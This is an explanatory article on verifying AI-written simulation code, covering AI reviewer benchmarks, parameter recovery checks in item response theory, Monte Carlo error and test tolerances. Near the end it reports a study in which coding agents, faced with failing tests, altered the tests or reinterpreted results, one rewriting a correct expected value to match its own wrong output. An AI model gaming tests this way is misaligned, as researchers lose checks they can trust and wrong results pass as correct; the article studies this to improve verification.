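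Each of 21 models received a paper and its code and had to list the discrepancies between them. Another model then judged whether the list included the known discrepancy. GPT-5 did best but found only 37 of the 81 real discrepancies (45.7 percent).

GPT-5 had also helped to build the data set by checking a description of each candidate discrepancy against the paper and the code, and only those it confirmed stayed in. It missed more than half of the 81 discrepancies when it had to find them itself, even though it had confirmed all of them when given descriptions. In an experiment with papers in economic theory, Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University similarly found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but does not yet reliably replace the human judgment needed to find it (*The Economist*, quoted in Cowen 2026, *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*).

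Baumgärtner and Gurevych also had GPT-5 plant 530 discrepancies in the code of other papers. GPT-5 found 71.3 percent of these, a far larger share than it found of the real ones. Models that did well on the planted discrepancies also did well on the real ones (the correlation was 0.94). Planted errors therefore seem useful for ranking reviewers, but using them can overestimate how much a reviewer will find in real code.

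These figures don't translate directly into a detection rate for silent deviations. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and later models are much stronger. The data set covers only meaningful differences between the described method and the code, not ordinary bugs. The task was also large, with a median of about 57,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of paper and code to read. A short simulation script with a precise specification should be easier to review.

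### What 99 percent recall means

More recent results are much better. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well AI reviewers detect errors in economics papers that estimate the effects of policies. They built a benchmark around their own list of error types, the Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED). The main measure is recall, the share of known errors a reviewer finds. The first reasoning models had a recall of about 30 percent. Eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models reached about 83 percent, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99 percent.

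The 99 percent comes from a test in which each paper has a single error to find. Recall falls when a paper has several, and AI-written code often does, as the MooseBench inputs with both wrong coefficients and wrong boundary conditions showed. Even a constant recall leaves more room for mistakes as errors accumulate. If a reviewer finds each error with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of finding all k of them is

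P(all found) = rᵏ

If code contains three errors and each is caught independently, the chance of catching all three is 58 percent with a recall of five sixths and 97 percent with a recall of 99 percent.

Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, which lower precision, the share of reported errors that are real. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision by having an expert judge errors reported by Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it. Their precision result therefore doesn't apply to the model that reached 99 percent recall. They also found that the reviewers' confidence scores were too unreliable to show when a paper no longer needs a human check.

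Recall on simulation code could also be lower because a reviewer may need the specification to recognize a silent deviation as a mistake. CRED covers types of error that matter in policy evaluation, so a reviewer can look for known kinds of mistake. In a simulation, however, fifty replications may be reasonable for one study and a serious departure from the plan in another. A reviewer who knows statistics well but doesn't have the specification would have no reason to object. Still, the rise from 30 to 99 percent is so large that the failures of 2025 models are poor evidence of what the best models miss now.

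### False alarms

A reviewer can reach high recall by objecting to almost everything. Suppose a specification has 50 requirements and the code violates one. A reviewer that detects 99 percent of violations but wrongly flags 4 percent of the requirements the code meets will raise, on average, about two false alarms for every violation it detects, so its precision is only about a third.

*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes what can happen when nobody checks the reported errors. A widely shared audit used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for mistakes in astrophysics papers and reported 872 "major errors". The audit covered about 50,000 papers, but it checked most of them only for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and AI-generated text. The 872 errors came from 659 papers that it examined more closely.

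Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the audit's claims. The first on the list concerned a paper that compares simulated galaxies with observed ones. According to the audit, the two agreed only because the paper mixed different methods of calibrating the observations. Torrey thought the paper's description of the match was perhaps generous, but supported by the evidence and not an error. The audit's proposed correction also relied heavily on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid. Durrett concludes that many of the supposed errors were the AI's own mistakes. Torrey examined too few claims to estimate the overall share of false alarms, but the case shows that the number of errors an audit reports can't be taken as the number of real errors.

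The same caution applies to AI reviews of AI-written research. According to the report that Cowen quotes, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's AI reviewer found at least one severe error in 842 of 1,000 AI-written economics papers. A separate AI review, with a brief human check for serious errors, raised 4,158 issues in 100 papers accepted by leading economics journals, or about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. The two reviews used different methods, so their results are not a fair comparison of AI and human authors. The second does show that someone may have to sort through many minor issues to find a serious one.

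Other reviewers have done better. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers. The AI reported mistakes in five of them, and all five were real. One was in a paper Castillo-Ramirez had co-written. Mathematicians can often settle whether a step in a proof is valid, whereas the dispute over the galaxy paper was partly about how strongly to word a conclusion. Checking code against a precise specification is closer to mathematics in this respect, because the code either includes the constant D or omits it.

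A reviewer can also find a real mistake but propose a wrong fix. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker for published AI papers could propose correct fixes for 75.8 percent of the mistakes it identified. If a coding agent automatically acts on every review comment, a false alarm or a bad fix can damage correct code, as happened when language models "repaired" MOOSE inputs to match a faulty specification.

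### A quick look and a full comparison

How much surface review catches depends heavily on how the reviewer reads the code. In a quick look, the reviewer asks whether the code seems sensible. In a full comparison, the reviewer finds the code for each entry in the specification and checks that the two agree. The table compares both methods on invented deviations in a simulation written in R.

| Specification | Code | Quick look | Full comparison |
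|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter model without D | `1/(1+exp(-1.7*a*(theta-b)))` | Sees a familiar formula | Finds the extra 1.7 |
| Abilities with mean 0 and variance 0.5 | `rnorm(1000, 0, 0.5)` | Sees the expected numbers | Finds the mistake if the reader knows that `rnorm` takes a standard deviation |
| Same abilities in every replication | Draws abilities inside the replication loop | Sees a correct command | Finds the mistake if the reader checks where the command is |
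| Maximum likelihood | Calls a package that uses a different method by default | Sees a suitable package | Finds the mistake only if the reader checks the package's settings |

A full comparison can catch all four deviations, but it takes time and knowledge of the software. The last one does not appear in the script. The comparison also covers only the choices that the specification states.

The MooseBench verifier showed that systematically comparing code with the request can work. But telling a model to make that comparison is not enough, since the reviewing model in Hammad and Nojiri's workflow repeatedly missed an unrequested criterion. Psychometric experts have also missed deviations in AI-written simulations, as a later section describes.

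The case for recovery checks is therefore strongest where researchers would otherwise skim the code or not read it at all, which the survey suggests was common in 2025. It is weaker where a current model or an expert checks the code against a complete specification item by item. A recovery check would then be useful only if it found mistakes that this comparison missed, or found the same mistakes with less effort. Neither SciCoQA nor CRED shows whether it would, because neither compares reading with recovery on the same code.

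Another option is to run the code and compare its output with known numbers. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, built an AI workflow that tries to reproduce each economics article's calculations from the published data and code, then looks for differences from the published results. Across 4,452 sets of data and code, it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Each discrepancy needs investigation, because the cause can be harmless, such as rounding or a typing error in a table. A new simulation has no published results to match, but a recovery check can supply the known numbers.

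## How does a recovery check expose a deviation?

An estimator fits whatever data it receives. If one line of the generator uses the wrong formula, the estimator finds the parameter values that best describe the wrong data, and these usually differ from the true values. Whether the researcher notices the difference depends on how they compare the two sets of values.

Two invented cases show how a recovery check exposes a deviation from the two-parameter logistic model. In both, a language model has written the data generator, and the researcher fits the generated data with an estimator they already trust. The figures are calculated from the formula for a sample so large that chance errors are negligible.

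### An extra constant in the generator

The specification leaves out the scaling constant D, but the generator includes it:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.7a(θ − b)))

This is the specified formula with 1.7a in place of a. The data are therefore exactly what the specified model would produce if every discrimination were 1.7 times as large. An estimator that fixes the abilities at mean 0 and standard deviation 1 returns these results:

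| Item | True a | Estimated a | True b | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.02 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.36 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.70 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.04 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.38 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Across the five items, the estimated discriminations have an average error of 0.70 and an RMSE of 0.73, but their correlation with the true values is 1. Someone who checked only the difficulties, or only the correlations, would conclude that recovery was perfect.

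An RMSE of 0.73 is large. *Comparison of two Bayesian methods to detect mode effects*, a simulation study about paper and computerised tests, reports an RMSE of 0.14 and a correlation of 0.9 for the recovered discriminations of the two-parameter model. The extra constant produces an error about five times as large, which would be noticeable in a single data set of reasonable size, but the correlation would be about as high as in that study.

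Some researchers nevertheless judge recovery by correlations. *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making* describes a recovery check with 100 simulated participants and calls the result excellent because true and fitted values correlated at about 0.99. The correlations alone could not show that the code was correct, though there is no sign of an error.

The factor of 1.7 also appears with real software. A tutorial on the website Embracing Heterogeneity uses the commercial program PARSCALE to fit the same answers to five items twice, first with D set to 1 and then with D set to 1.7. The first item's discrimination is 2.522 in the first fit and 1.483 in the second. For all five items, the ratio of the first estimate to the second is within 0.001 of 1.7.

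A language model could easily pick up the constant from an example. In mirt, a widely used R package for item response theory, the first example on the data generator's help page takes a published table of discriminations and multiplies them all by 1.702. Code that copied this step into a study without D would contain the deviation. In irtQ, another R package, the constant is a setting of the generator, and *Simulated Response Data* gives its default as 1.

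Where the error appears depends on what the estimator holds fixed. Suppose every true discrimination is 1, and the estimator keeps them at 1 but estimates the spread of the abilities. The generator's exponent contains

1.7(θ − b) = 1.7θ − 1.7b

so the abilities now seem to have a standard deviation of 1.7, and each difficulty comes back as 1.7b. The same extra constant that left the difficulties untouched in the table now distorts them.

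### A reversed sign

In the second case, the specification asks for a(θ − b) in the exponent, but the generator uses aθ + b. The two are easy to confuse because both are standard ways of writing the model. Rewriting the generator's version in the specified form gives

aθ + b = a(θ − (−b/a))

so the estimator returns −b/a as the difficulty. The discriminations come back correctly. With three items that all have a = 1, the difficulties are:

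| True b | Estimated b | Error |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 |

The easiest item now appears hardest. Yet the average error is (2 + 0 − 2)/3 = 0, so a researcher who averaged the bias over items would see no problem. The RMSE is √(8/3), or about 1.63, and the correlation is −1. Coverage would be about one third, because the intervals for the outer two items would miss their true values and about 95 percent of those for the middle item would contain its true value.

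Calculating the bias separately for each item, averaged over replications, would also reveal the mistake, since the bias is 2 for the first item and −2 for the last. But researchers often average over items. They have little choice when there is only one data set. Harwell and colleagues explain that each parameter then has just one estimate, so a summary can only be taken across items.

This deviation is plausible because software packages use different conventions. mirt uses aθ + d, where the intercept d is larger for easier items. TAM, another R package, uses aθ − ξ. A third, lsasim, takes a and b in their traditional form. For the first item in the Embracing Heterogeneity tutorial, mirt reports an intercept of −2.14 and TAM reports 2.15, while the traditional difficulty is 0.85.

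An AI model that passes difficulties to mirt's generator as intercepts reproduces the reversed sign exactly. The help page shows how to convert difficulties to intercepts first. Confusingly, it also has an example for a different type of statistical model in which the same argument takes difficulties.

### Choosing true values that reveal mistakes

The errors in the second case cancelled only because the true difficulties were symmetric around zero. If the true difficulties had been 0, 1 and 2, the estimates would have been 0, −1 and −2, and the average error would have been −2. Researchers often draw difficulties from a normal distribution with mean 0, which makes them roughly symmetric around zero.

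Other convenient values can also hide mistakes. An item with b = 0 cannot reveal a reversed sign on b. If every discrimination is 1, the check cannot distinguish a(θ − b) from aθ − b, which a programmer can write by leaving out the brackets. With a = 2 and b = 1, the second formula gives an estimated difficulty of 0.5 instead of 1, so the mistake is obvious.

A less tidy set of items exposes the error more clearly. If the discriminations are 0.8, 1.3 and 1.7 and the difficulties are −0.4, 0.9 and 1.6, the reversed sign gives estimated difficulties of 0.50, −0.69 and −0.94. The average error is then −1.08, so even this weakest summary reveals a problem. The values should still be plausible for a real test, since Wilson and Collins point out that parameters outside a certain range can be hard to recover even when the code is correct.

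Wilson and Collins also recommend plotting the estimates against the true values, which shows more than a correlation does. If recovery is good, the points lie close to the line where the two are equal. In the first case, the discriminations would lie on a line 1.7 times as steep. In the second, the difficulties would lie on a line sloping downwards.

### What each summary can miss

Summary measures of recovery can disagree strongly even when nobody suspects the code. In *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, the estimated difficulties had an average RMSE of 8.11, which is large given that most difficulties on a real test lie between about −3 and 3. Yet their average correlation with the true difficulties was 0.81 and their average bias was only 0.24, both of which seem acceptable. Large errors in opposite directions had evidently cancelled in the bias.

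The same study reports a mean absolute error of 4.68, which is the average size of the errors, ignoring sign. Feinberg and Rubright recommend checking the RMSE against this measure because extreme values affect it much less. The gap between 4.68 and the RMSE of 8.11 suggests that some estimates were extremely far off. Very small samples probably contributed, since the RMSE of the discriminations was 7.00 with samples of 25 and 0.21 with samples of 500.

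Some deviations affect only the stated uncertainty of the estimates. White and colleagues have seen programs store a variance where the user meant to store a standard error. In the one-question example from the first section, the standard error is about 0.065, so the variance is about 0.004. A 95 percent interval should extend 0.13 on each side of the estimate, but one computed from the variance would extend only 0.008. About one interval in ten would then contain the true difficulty, while bias, RMSE and correlation would not change.

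Coverage reveals this mistake, and so does comparing two kinds of standard error. The empirical standard error is the standard deviation of the estimates across replications. The model-based standard error is the average of the standard errors that the program reports, which are meant to estimate that standard deviation. If the code is right and the method works in that setting, the two should roughly agree.

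The table lists some possible deviations and the summaries that would show or miss them.

| Deviation | Effect on the results | Summaries that show it | Summaries that can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator includes 1.7, estimator does not | Discriminations are 1.7 times too large | Bias and RMSE of a | Correlation; every summary of b |
| Estimator includes 1.7, generator does not | Discriminations are 0.59 times their true size | Bias and RMSE of a | Correlation; every summary of b |
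| Generator uses aθ + b | Difficulties come back as −b/a | RMSE and correlation of b; bias of each item | Bias of b averaged over items |
| Generator uses aθ − b | Difficulties come back as b/a | RMSE of b, if the discriminations are not all 1 | Correlation; every summary, if they are all 1 |
| Abilities have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of a variance of 0.5 | Discriminations are 29% too small, and difficulties are 41% too far from 0 | Bias of a; RMSE of a and b | Correlation; every summary of a and b, if the researcher rescales the estimates first |
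| Program stores a variance as a standard error | Intervals are far too narrow | Coverage; model-based against empirical standard error | Bias, RMSE and correlation |
| Generator draws abilities once and reuses them, against the specification | Estimates vary too little between replications | Model-based against empirical standard error | Bias, RMSE and correlation |

The row on the spread of abilities assumes an estimator that fixes the standard deviation at the specified value, √0.5 or 0.71. The generated abilities have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is only 0.71 times the specified value. Because the estimator can't adjust the spread of abilities, the error appears in the item parameters, and it returns 0.71a for each discrimination and b/0.71, or 1.41b, for each difficulty.

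The check can miss this deviation if the researcher rescales the estimates to match the true values before comparing them. Rescaling, which is normally good practice, multiplies every difficulty by some number and divides every discrimination by the same number. Here, a factor of 0.71 turns 1.41b back into b and 0.71a back into a, so all the item parameters look right. Rescaling cannot hide the extra constant in the same way, because a factor of 1.7 would correct the discriminations but make the difficulties 1.7 times too large.

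The simplest protection is to have the estimator use the ability distribution from the specification, so that no rescaling is needed. Feinberg and Rubright avoid rescaling in their exam example by holding the difficulties fixed. A researcher who does need to rescale can compare the standard deviation of the generated abilities directly with the one in the specification.

Because each summary misses something, a researcher should look at several. The bias and RMSE of each item, the coverage and the two standard errors would together show every deviation in the table, provided that the true values are varied and the researcher has not removed the evidence by rescaling. A researcher can also test the check itself by planting a mistake and seeing whether it shows. R-bloggers' *Post 2* (2013) did this with a generator for the two-parameter model, introducing bugs to find out how robust two checks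 of the data were.

The pattern of errors can also suggest the cause. If the discriminations are 1.7 times too large and the difficulties are right, the most likely cause is the scaling constant. If the discriminations are too large by some factor and the difficulties are too small by the same factor, the abilities are probably too spread out. A reversed sign in the difficulties suggests that the code mixes up difficulties and intercepts.

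### Checking in stages

A wrong number at the end of a simulation study could come from any of its steps. White and colleagues, who developed their advice after finding mistakes in their own and their collaborators' studies, recommend building and checking the study in stages. If each stage works before the researcher starts the next, a new problem probably comes from the part just added.

It helps to include a setting with a known answer. White and colleagues use a study of missing data as their running example. It compares complete-case analysis, which leaves out everyone with a missing value, with multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values. They also analyse the full data, before deleting any values, and include a setting in which values go missing purely at random. In that setting, all three analyses should in theory be essentially unbiased, with the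 full data giving the most precise estimates and complete-case analysis the least precise.

The finished study matched the prediction. All three biases were within 0.01 of zero, and the empirical standard errors were 0.43 for the full data, 0.45 for multiple imputation and 0.52 for complete-case analysis. If complete-case analysis had been more precise than the full data, that would have been a good reason to suspect the code before looking at any new finding.

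In psychometrics, a long test with many examinees and moderate item parameters can serve the same purpose. For the more demanding three-parameter model, *How Well Does Monte Carlo Simulation Perform in Generating Datasets* reports accurate recovery with at least 40 items and more than 1,000 examinees, preferably 2,000. Simulating examinees takes very little compute, so a code check can use far more.

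**Separate generation from analysis.** White and colleagues put data generation, data analysis and the calculation of summaries in separate parts of the program. The researcher can then replace one part and keep the rest. This matters when a language model has written both the generator and the estimator, because a failed recovery check then shows only that they disagree. (If both contain the same error, they may agree and the check may pass, a problem that a later section covers.)

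Two substitutions can locate the fault. First, the researcher analyses the new generator's data with an established package. If those estimates are also wrong, the generator is the likely cause. Second, the researcher runs the new estimator on data with a known result. Harwell and colleagues suggest LSAT-6, a set of answers to a law school admission test for which estimates have been published. If the new estimator cannot reproduce them, it probably contains a mistake or uses a different convention, such as including D.

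White and colleagues simulate one very large data set of 100,000 people and examine it with simple tools, such as histograms and cross-tabulations, before fitting any model. This can reveal a fault in the generator without using an estimator.

Both invented cases would show up here. If an item has a = 1 and b = 1, and abilities have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 30 percent of people should answer it correctly according to the specification. With the reversed sign, about 70 percent do. The extra constant of 1.7 is easier to see among people whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty. They should succeed 73 percent of the time, but with the constant they succeed 85 percent of the time. The researcher can make this comparison because everyone's ability is available from the generator.

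In *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*, Gurdil, Soguksu and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 write R code to generate data from the two-parameter model, and tested whether the data met the assumptions of item response theory and the conditions of the simulation.

Checking the data can also confirm that they contain the problem the study is about. In the missing-data example, an exposure has no effect on a disease, but a third variable influences both. The large data set showed the expected misleading association between exposure and disease, with a log odds ratio of 0.74 in the Stata version and 0.70 in the R version. Without this association, the study could not have tested whether imputation properly handles the third variable.

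White and colleagues then fit the generating model to the large data set and run the study's own analyses on it. They also check background details such as the number of observations. If the generating model recovers its parameters but one of the study's analyses that should work in this setting does not, the fault is probably in the analysis code.

The next stage uses a few replications to test the loop that repeats the study and the file that stores the results. White and colleagues find that three are often enough. They display all output on the screen, check the size of each data set, and compare the stored estimates with the displayed ones. A mismatch may mean that the program stored a variance instead of a standard error, or log odds ratios while the screen shows odds ratios. In a psychometric study, the file might contain mirt's intercepts under the heading "difficulty".

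They also check that the second and third replications differ. A program that resets the random number generator at the wrong point, such as the end of each replication, can produce the same data repeatedly. Five hundred replications would then contain little more information than one or two. In *Generating a simple silicon detector simulation with an open-weight large language model* (2026), a fixed seed (the starting value for the random numbers) similarly caused several runs with identical input files to give identical output. This was harmless because nobody was using the runs to measure random variation.

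White and colleagues also store either the state of the random number generator at the start of each replication or the data set itself. If a replication gives a strange estimate, they can recreate its data and look for the cause, which may be a failed estimation rather than a bug.

**Compare the two standard errors.** With the full set of replications, the researcher can compare the model-based and empirical standard errors. To show what a mismatch looks like, White and colleagues changed their example so that every replication started from the same full data set and only the deleted values differed. The results from the Stata version were:

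| Analysis | Model-based standard error | Empirical standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete cases | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Multiple imputation | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The analysis program treats each data set as a new sample of people, so its standard errors include the variation between samples. But the replications all used the same people, so the estimates varied much less than the standard errors implied. One solution is to draw a full new data set for each replication.

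White and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in a simulation study of meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials. They generated data under a common-effect model, in which the treatment had the same effect in every trial, and under a random-effects model, in which the effect varied from trial to trial. With the random-effects data, the model-based standard errors were larger than the empirical ones.

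To track down such a problem, they recommend asking in which settings it occurs. Here it occurred when the data included random effects, so the program's handling of them was a natural place to look. The program had drawn the random effects once, at the start of the study, and reused them in every replication, so the analysis allowed for variation that the simulated data did not contain. When the program drew new random effects each time, the mismatch disappeared. Each data set would have looked normal on its own, since the mistake affected only how the replications related to one another.

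The psychometric counterpart is a generator that reuses the same abilities. Its effect may be much smaller. Consider a single item with a = 1 and b = 0, and abilities with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If each replication uses N new people, the proportion of correct answers has a variance of

p(1 − p)/N = 0.25/N

where p = 0.5 is the overall chance of success. If the same people return each time, only their answers vary, and the variance is

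(average of P(1 − P) over people)/N ≈ 0.207/N

The empirical standard error falls by about 9 percent, since √(0.207/0.25) is 0.91. The model-based standard error does not fall, as long as the estimator treats the examinees as a random sample.

A gap of 9 percent is easy to overlook because, with 50 replications, it would be no larger than the Monte Carlo error in the comparison. White and colleagues' finished study used 1,000 replications, which reduced that error to about 2 percent. Even then, with correct code, the model-based standard errors were 3 to 6 percent smaller than the empirical ones. Reused abilities shift the difference the other way, toward larger model-based standard errors, so its sign is informative as well as its size.

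The specification determines which result is correct. If it requires new abilities in every replication, a model-based standard error that is clearly larger than the spread of the estimates across replications suggests that the code reuses the old abilities. If it requires the same abilities throughout, the standard error should be larger than the spread. If it isn't, a model may have started drawing new abilities when it rewrote the code late in a session.

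## When does poor recovery mean that the code is wrong?

A recovery check fails when the estimates miss the true values by more than the researcher allowed. A mistake in the code can cause this, but so can chance, too little data or a weakness in the method.

### Too few replications

Chance alone can make correct code look biased. For example, White and colleagues found an apparent bias of −0.094 in a 100-replication trial, but the Monte Carlo standard error was 0.049, so the bias was less than two standard errors from zero.

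A small run can also miss a real error. If the true bias had been −0.094, a test at the 5 percent level with 100 replications would have detected it only about half the time. The number of replications needed to do better is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

where d is the smallest bias worth detecting and s is again the standard deviation of the estimates. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a bias of size d (the test's power). If s is 0.15, detecting a bias of 0.05 takes (2.8 × 3)² = 70.6, or 71 replications. Detecting a bias of 0.01 takes (2.8 × 15)² = 1,764.

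The R package rsimsum has a function for this formula, but its default power is 50 percent. That setting changes the 0.84 to 0, which lowers the answer for a bias of 0.05 from 71 replications to 35. The function's help text, *Compute number of simulations required*, also describes s as a variance, although the formula and both examples use a standard deviation. A person or language model that followed the description would enter 0.0225 instead of 0.15, and the function would return 2 replications even at 80 percent power.

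### Correct code that misses the true values

More replications do not help if the estimator is biased, as logistic regression is in small samples. Small samples also produce data sets on which the estimator fails completely.

The one-question example shows both problems. When b is 2, an average test taker succeeds 11.9 percent of the time. If only 20 people are simulated, nobody answers correctly in about 8 percent of data sets, and the estimate, ln(20/0), is infinite. If the program drops those data sets, the remaining estimates average 2.04. If it instead adds 0.5 to the counts of correct and incorrect answers in those data sets, a standard repair, the average is 2.17. The code is correct either way, but the second rule makes the bias about four times as large.

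Data sets dropped because estimation failed are the ones in which the parameters looked hardest to recover. Morris and colleagues warn that failed estimates are rarely a random subset, and that losing even 1 percent of all estimates can matter in a study of very small biases. The specification should therefore say how to handle failed estimates.

Outlying estimates can do more damage than missing ones because they stay in the averages. White and colleagues deliberately made the data in their example so sparse that, in some data sets, nobody with complete records had the disease. For those data sets, R's standard function returned estimates mostly between −10 and −20, with standard errors in the thousands. Stata dropped the exposure from the model and reported an estimate of 0 with a standard error of 0. Ten estimates of −15 among 1,000 would shift the average by −0.15 and barely change the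 coverage. White and colleagues recommend plotting each standard error against its estimate to spot such cases. The researcher can then choose a less extreme setting or program a backup method for those data sets.

Sometimes the data contain almost no information about a parameter, which statisticians call weak identification. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (Jarma, Dall and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic example, in which a researcher estimates the concentration of organisms in a liquid by checking which small samples show growth. With an average of 10 organisms per sample, only about one sample in 22,000 contains none, and with an average of 20, empty samples are even rarer. In both cases all the samples will almost certainly show growth, so no estimator can tell the two concentrations apart. The remedy is to change the experiment by diluting the liquid repeatedly until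 some samples show no growth. Similarly, when nearly everyone answers a test question correctly, the answers reveal little about the question's discrimination, which is how well it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones.

Changing the size of the simulation helps to separate these causes:

| Cause of the miss | With more replications | With more data in each replication | Another sign |
|---|---|---|---|
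| Too few replications | Shrinks | Usually shrinks | Miss is under about two Monte Carlo standard errors |
| Small-sample bias | Stays | Shrinks | Established software shows the same bias |
| Weak identification | Stays | Shrinks slowly, if at all | Very wide intervals |
| Failed or outlying estimates | Stays or jumps about | Usually disappears | A few extreme points in the plot |
| Mistake in the code | Stays | Usually stays | Established software gives different estimates from the same data, or recovers the true values from correctly generated data |

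### False alarms and tolerances

A recovery check on a 40-item test under the two-parameter model compares 80 estimates with their true values. Suppose each comparison has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and they are all independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is then

1 − 0.95⁸⁰ = 0.98

so a correct program would almost always fail. On average, four parameters would look wrong. The comparisons are not really independent, since the same answers determine an item's difficulty and its discrimination. That changes the 98 percent somewhat, but not the average of four.

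The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons. Each parameter then has to miss by 3.42 Monte Carlo standard errors instead of 1.96 to count as a failure, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5 percent, even if the comparisons are related. The stricter threshold lowers power. With 3.42 in place of 1.96 in the formula, detecting a bias of 0.05 takes 164 replications instead of 71.

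*Unit Testing for MCMC and other Monte Carlo Methods* (Gandy and Scott, 2020) proposes a way to keep false alarms rare without making every test slow. The procedure corrects the smallest p-value for the number of comparisons. The code fails if the corrected value is extremely small and passes if it is above about 0.15. Otherwise, the procedure runs another round with four times as much data, up to a maximum of seven rounds. The default settings limit false alarms to 1 in 100,000 over all rounds. For correct code, the extra rounds add about 69 percent to the average computing time.

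In one example, the first round gave a p-value of 0.076 and the larger second round gave 0.56, so the code passed. The test has a low false-alarm rate, but its first round still exposed a wrong formula in a 1999 signal-processing algorithm that many later papers had reused.

A small p-value shows only that a bias exists, and with enough replications a correct program will fail a significance test because of a trivial small-sample bias. The researcher can instead set a tolerance, the largest bias that would not matter, and compare it with the 95 percent interval for the bias. The code passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the result is undecided and the researcher needs to run more replications.

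For example, suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.15 and an average error of 0.03. After 71 replications, the 95% confidence interval for the average error runs from about −0.005 to 0.065. The result is undecided because the interval extends past the tolerance. If the average error is still 0.03 after 1,000 replications, the interval runs from 0.021 to 0.039. It excludes zero, which indicates a real bias, but the code passes because the whole interval is within the tolerance.

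The tolerance also has to suit the amount of data. In the one-question example with 1,000 people, the standard error is 0.065, so a tolerance of 0.1 would reject correct code in about one run in eight. With 100,000 people, the standard error is 0.0065, and a tolerance of 0.02 would rarely reject correct code.

### Recovery tests in R packages

Some software developers already run recovery checks as automated tests. rOpenSci, an organisation that reviews R packages, recommends them for statistical software. The table shows four entries from rOpenSci's *Standards* and how the developers of galamm, an R package for models of repeated and grouped measurements, applied them.

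| Standard | What it asks for | One of galamm's tests |
|---|---|---|
| G5.6 | The software returns the expected values for data with known properties | Simulates three measurements per person, with a true effect of 1 and a true standard deviation between people of 1 |
| G5.6a | Recovery within a defined tolerance, not exactly | Both estimates must lie between 0 and 2 |
| G5.6b | Several random seeds | Repeats the test with seeds 1 to 10, with 100 people each time |
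| G5.7 | Performance changes as expected when the data change | The average squared error must fall from 100 people to 200 and again to 400 |

A recovery check needs a stated tolerance because testthat, R's usual testing tool, accepts a difference of only about 0.000000015 by default. That suits a calculation with one exact answer, but almost no estimate from random data would pass.

The limits of 0 and 2 are so wide that the program would usually pass for all ten seeds even if a mistake made the estimated standard deviation between people 1.7 times its true value of 1. The test with growing samples is better at catching such a mistake, because an error of 0.7 does not shrink as people are added. The average squared error would stay near 0.49 and fall twice in a row only by luck.

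However, correct code can fail that test too, because the test uses only ten data sets of each size. If the estimates are roughly normal and their variance halves when the number of people doubles, the average squared error of one parameter falls at both steps about 71 percent of the time. The test requires this of two parameters, so correct code would pass with only about half of all seeds. The galamm developers fixed the seed at 10, so the test gives the same result every time as long as the code stays the same. With 100 data sets of each size, correct code would pass with almost any seed.

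### Adjusting the test until it passes

A developer whose program fails a random test can try another seed. This does no harm if the code is correct. But if the code contains a mistake that the check detects 80 percent of the time, the chance of getting at least one pass is 49 percent in three tries and 89 percent in ten. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) warns that rerunning flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code, may hide real bugs. Gandy and Scott's procedure avoids this problem because it treats a failure as final and runs another round only when the result is undecided.

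Developers often fix a test's random seed permanently. Dutta, Arunachalam and Misailovic (2022), in *To Seed or Not to Seed*, found 461 tests in 114 machine-learning projects that failed without a fixed seed. They call the practice a "workaround" that can cause developers to miss bugs. They tried alternatives for 42 of the tests, such as adjusting the limits, and developers had accepted 19 of these changes when the study appeared.

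Well-designed random tests can be stable without a fixed seed. Jarma and colleagues ran 123 tests of statistical models 200 times each, and only 6 gave mixed results, all on complex models. Each of the three recovery tests gave the same result every time, but three tests are too few to generalize to other recovery checks.

Loosening the tolerance has the same effect as changing the seed, and coding agents sometimes do something similar. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave agents 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend and deform. They examined 249 incorrect programs that agents had submitted as finished. In 30 cases (12 percent), the agent responded to a mismatch by changing the test or reinterpreting its result. One agent replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched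 its own wrong output. In 11 cases (4 percent), the tests were too lenient to catch a meaningful error. One tolerance was larger than the expected answer, so a program that always returned zero would have passed.

These percentages cover only wrong programs, so they do not measure how often agents tamper with tests overall. Language models sorted the cases, and the three initial judges fully agreed on only 104 of the 249.

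Human researchers can also be tempted to adjust a simulation to get the result they want. In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) list several such practices in studies that compare statistical methods, including choosing the seed, the number of replications or the rule for failed estimates based on the results. To show how easily these practices mislead, they invented a prediction method with no expected advantage, and their preregistered study found none. They then changed how the data were generated, removed a competing method and reported only some of the results, which made their method look superior.

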